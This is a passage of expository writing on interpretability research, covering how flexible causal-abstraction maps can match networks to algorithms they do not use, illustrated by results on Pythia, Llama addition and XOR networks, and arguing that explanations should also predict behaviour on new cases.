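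Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes, roughly, that the network solves the task, has room for the algorithm's steps, and keeps enough information in every layer to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then work much like Block's table, recognising each input and supplying whatever value the algorithm requires.

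They showed that this also happens in practice, even with networks that can't do the task. The task was to continue text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm determined the order of the names and used it to choose Juana. With a flexible map, untrained language models with random weights matched this algorithm in 100% of swaps.

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that maps only slightly more flexible than rotations can still mislead. They looked for a feature that a competent model of English shouldn't have, one that uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1b, a small language model, they found a map under which swapping a man for a woman made the plural verb more likely. The map had linked a direction in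 the model's internal values that separates men from women to one that changes the verb, although the model itself doesn't connect the two.

The same thing seems to have happened with the carry. Swaps made with one of these maps could change Llama 3.1 8B's answers to two-digit additions by ten, as the carry algorithm predicts. But removing the two dimensions that the map used only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the model had been using those dimensions to carry, it should have made many more mistakes, unless other parts of the network compensated. A tester who relied on the successful swaps to reduce 10⁴⁰ cases to 4,000 would have no good reason to think that the model would get the untested cases right.

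Even without a trained map, several explanations can fit one network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and the researchers found 85 parts of it that could compute XOR alone, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network, all of which passed every swap.

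XOR has only four input combinations, which may leave unusually many explanations open. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several such functions at once, they found fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. But larger networks generally had more. In part of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 smaller parts that could each do the same task as the whole.

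They suggest that having many explanations may not matter if each helps us predict or control the network. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants XOR computed correctly, because she can try all four cases. But if the explanations differ about what the network would do after some alteration, anyone relying on those predictions needs to know which explanation to trust. Choosing the simplest isn't always enough, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments.

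*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Thomas Icard and co-authors, 2025) accepts the proof that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm, and even allows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what a solver will do in new cases, or after further training of the kind used in the inductive bias probe. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage when arrows replace the faces. If she can't, that explanation was wrong or too broad.

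The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues failed a test of this kind. When a map was tested on sentences with different names from those in its training sentences, the swaps no longer reliably gave the predicted answers. Simpler maps have done better in some cases. Icard and his co-authors cite work by Huang and colleagues in which internal values found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would be right on variants of a task. In one example, the task was to judge whether a price lies between two limits, and the variant changed the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.
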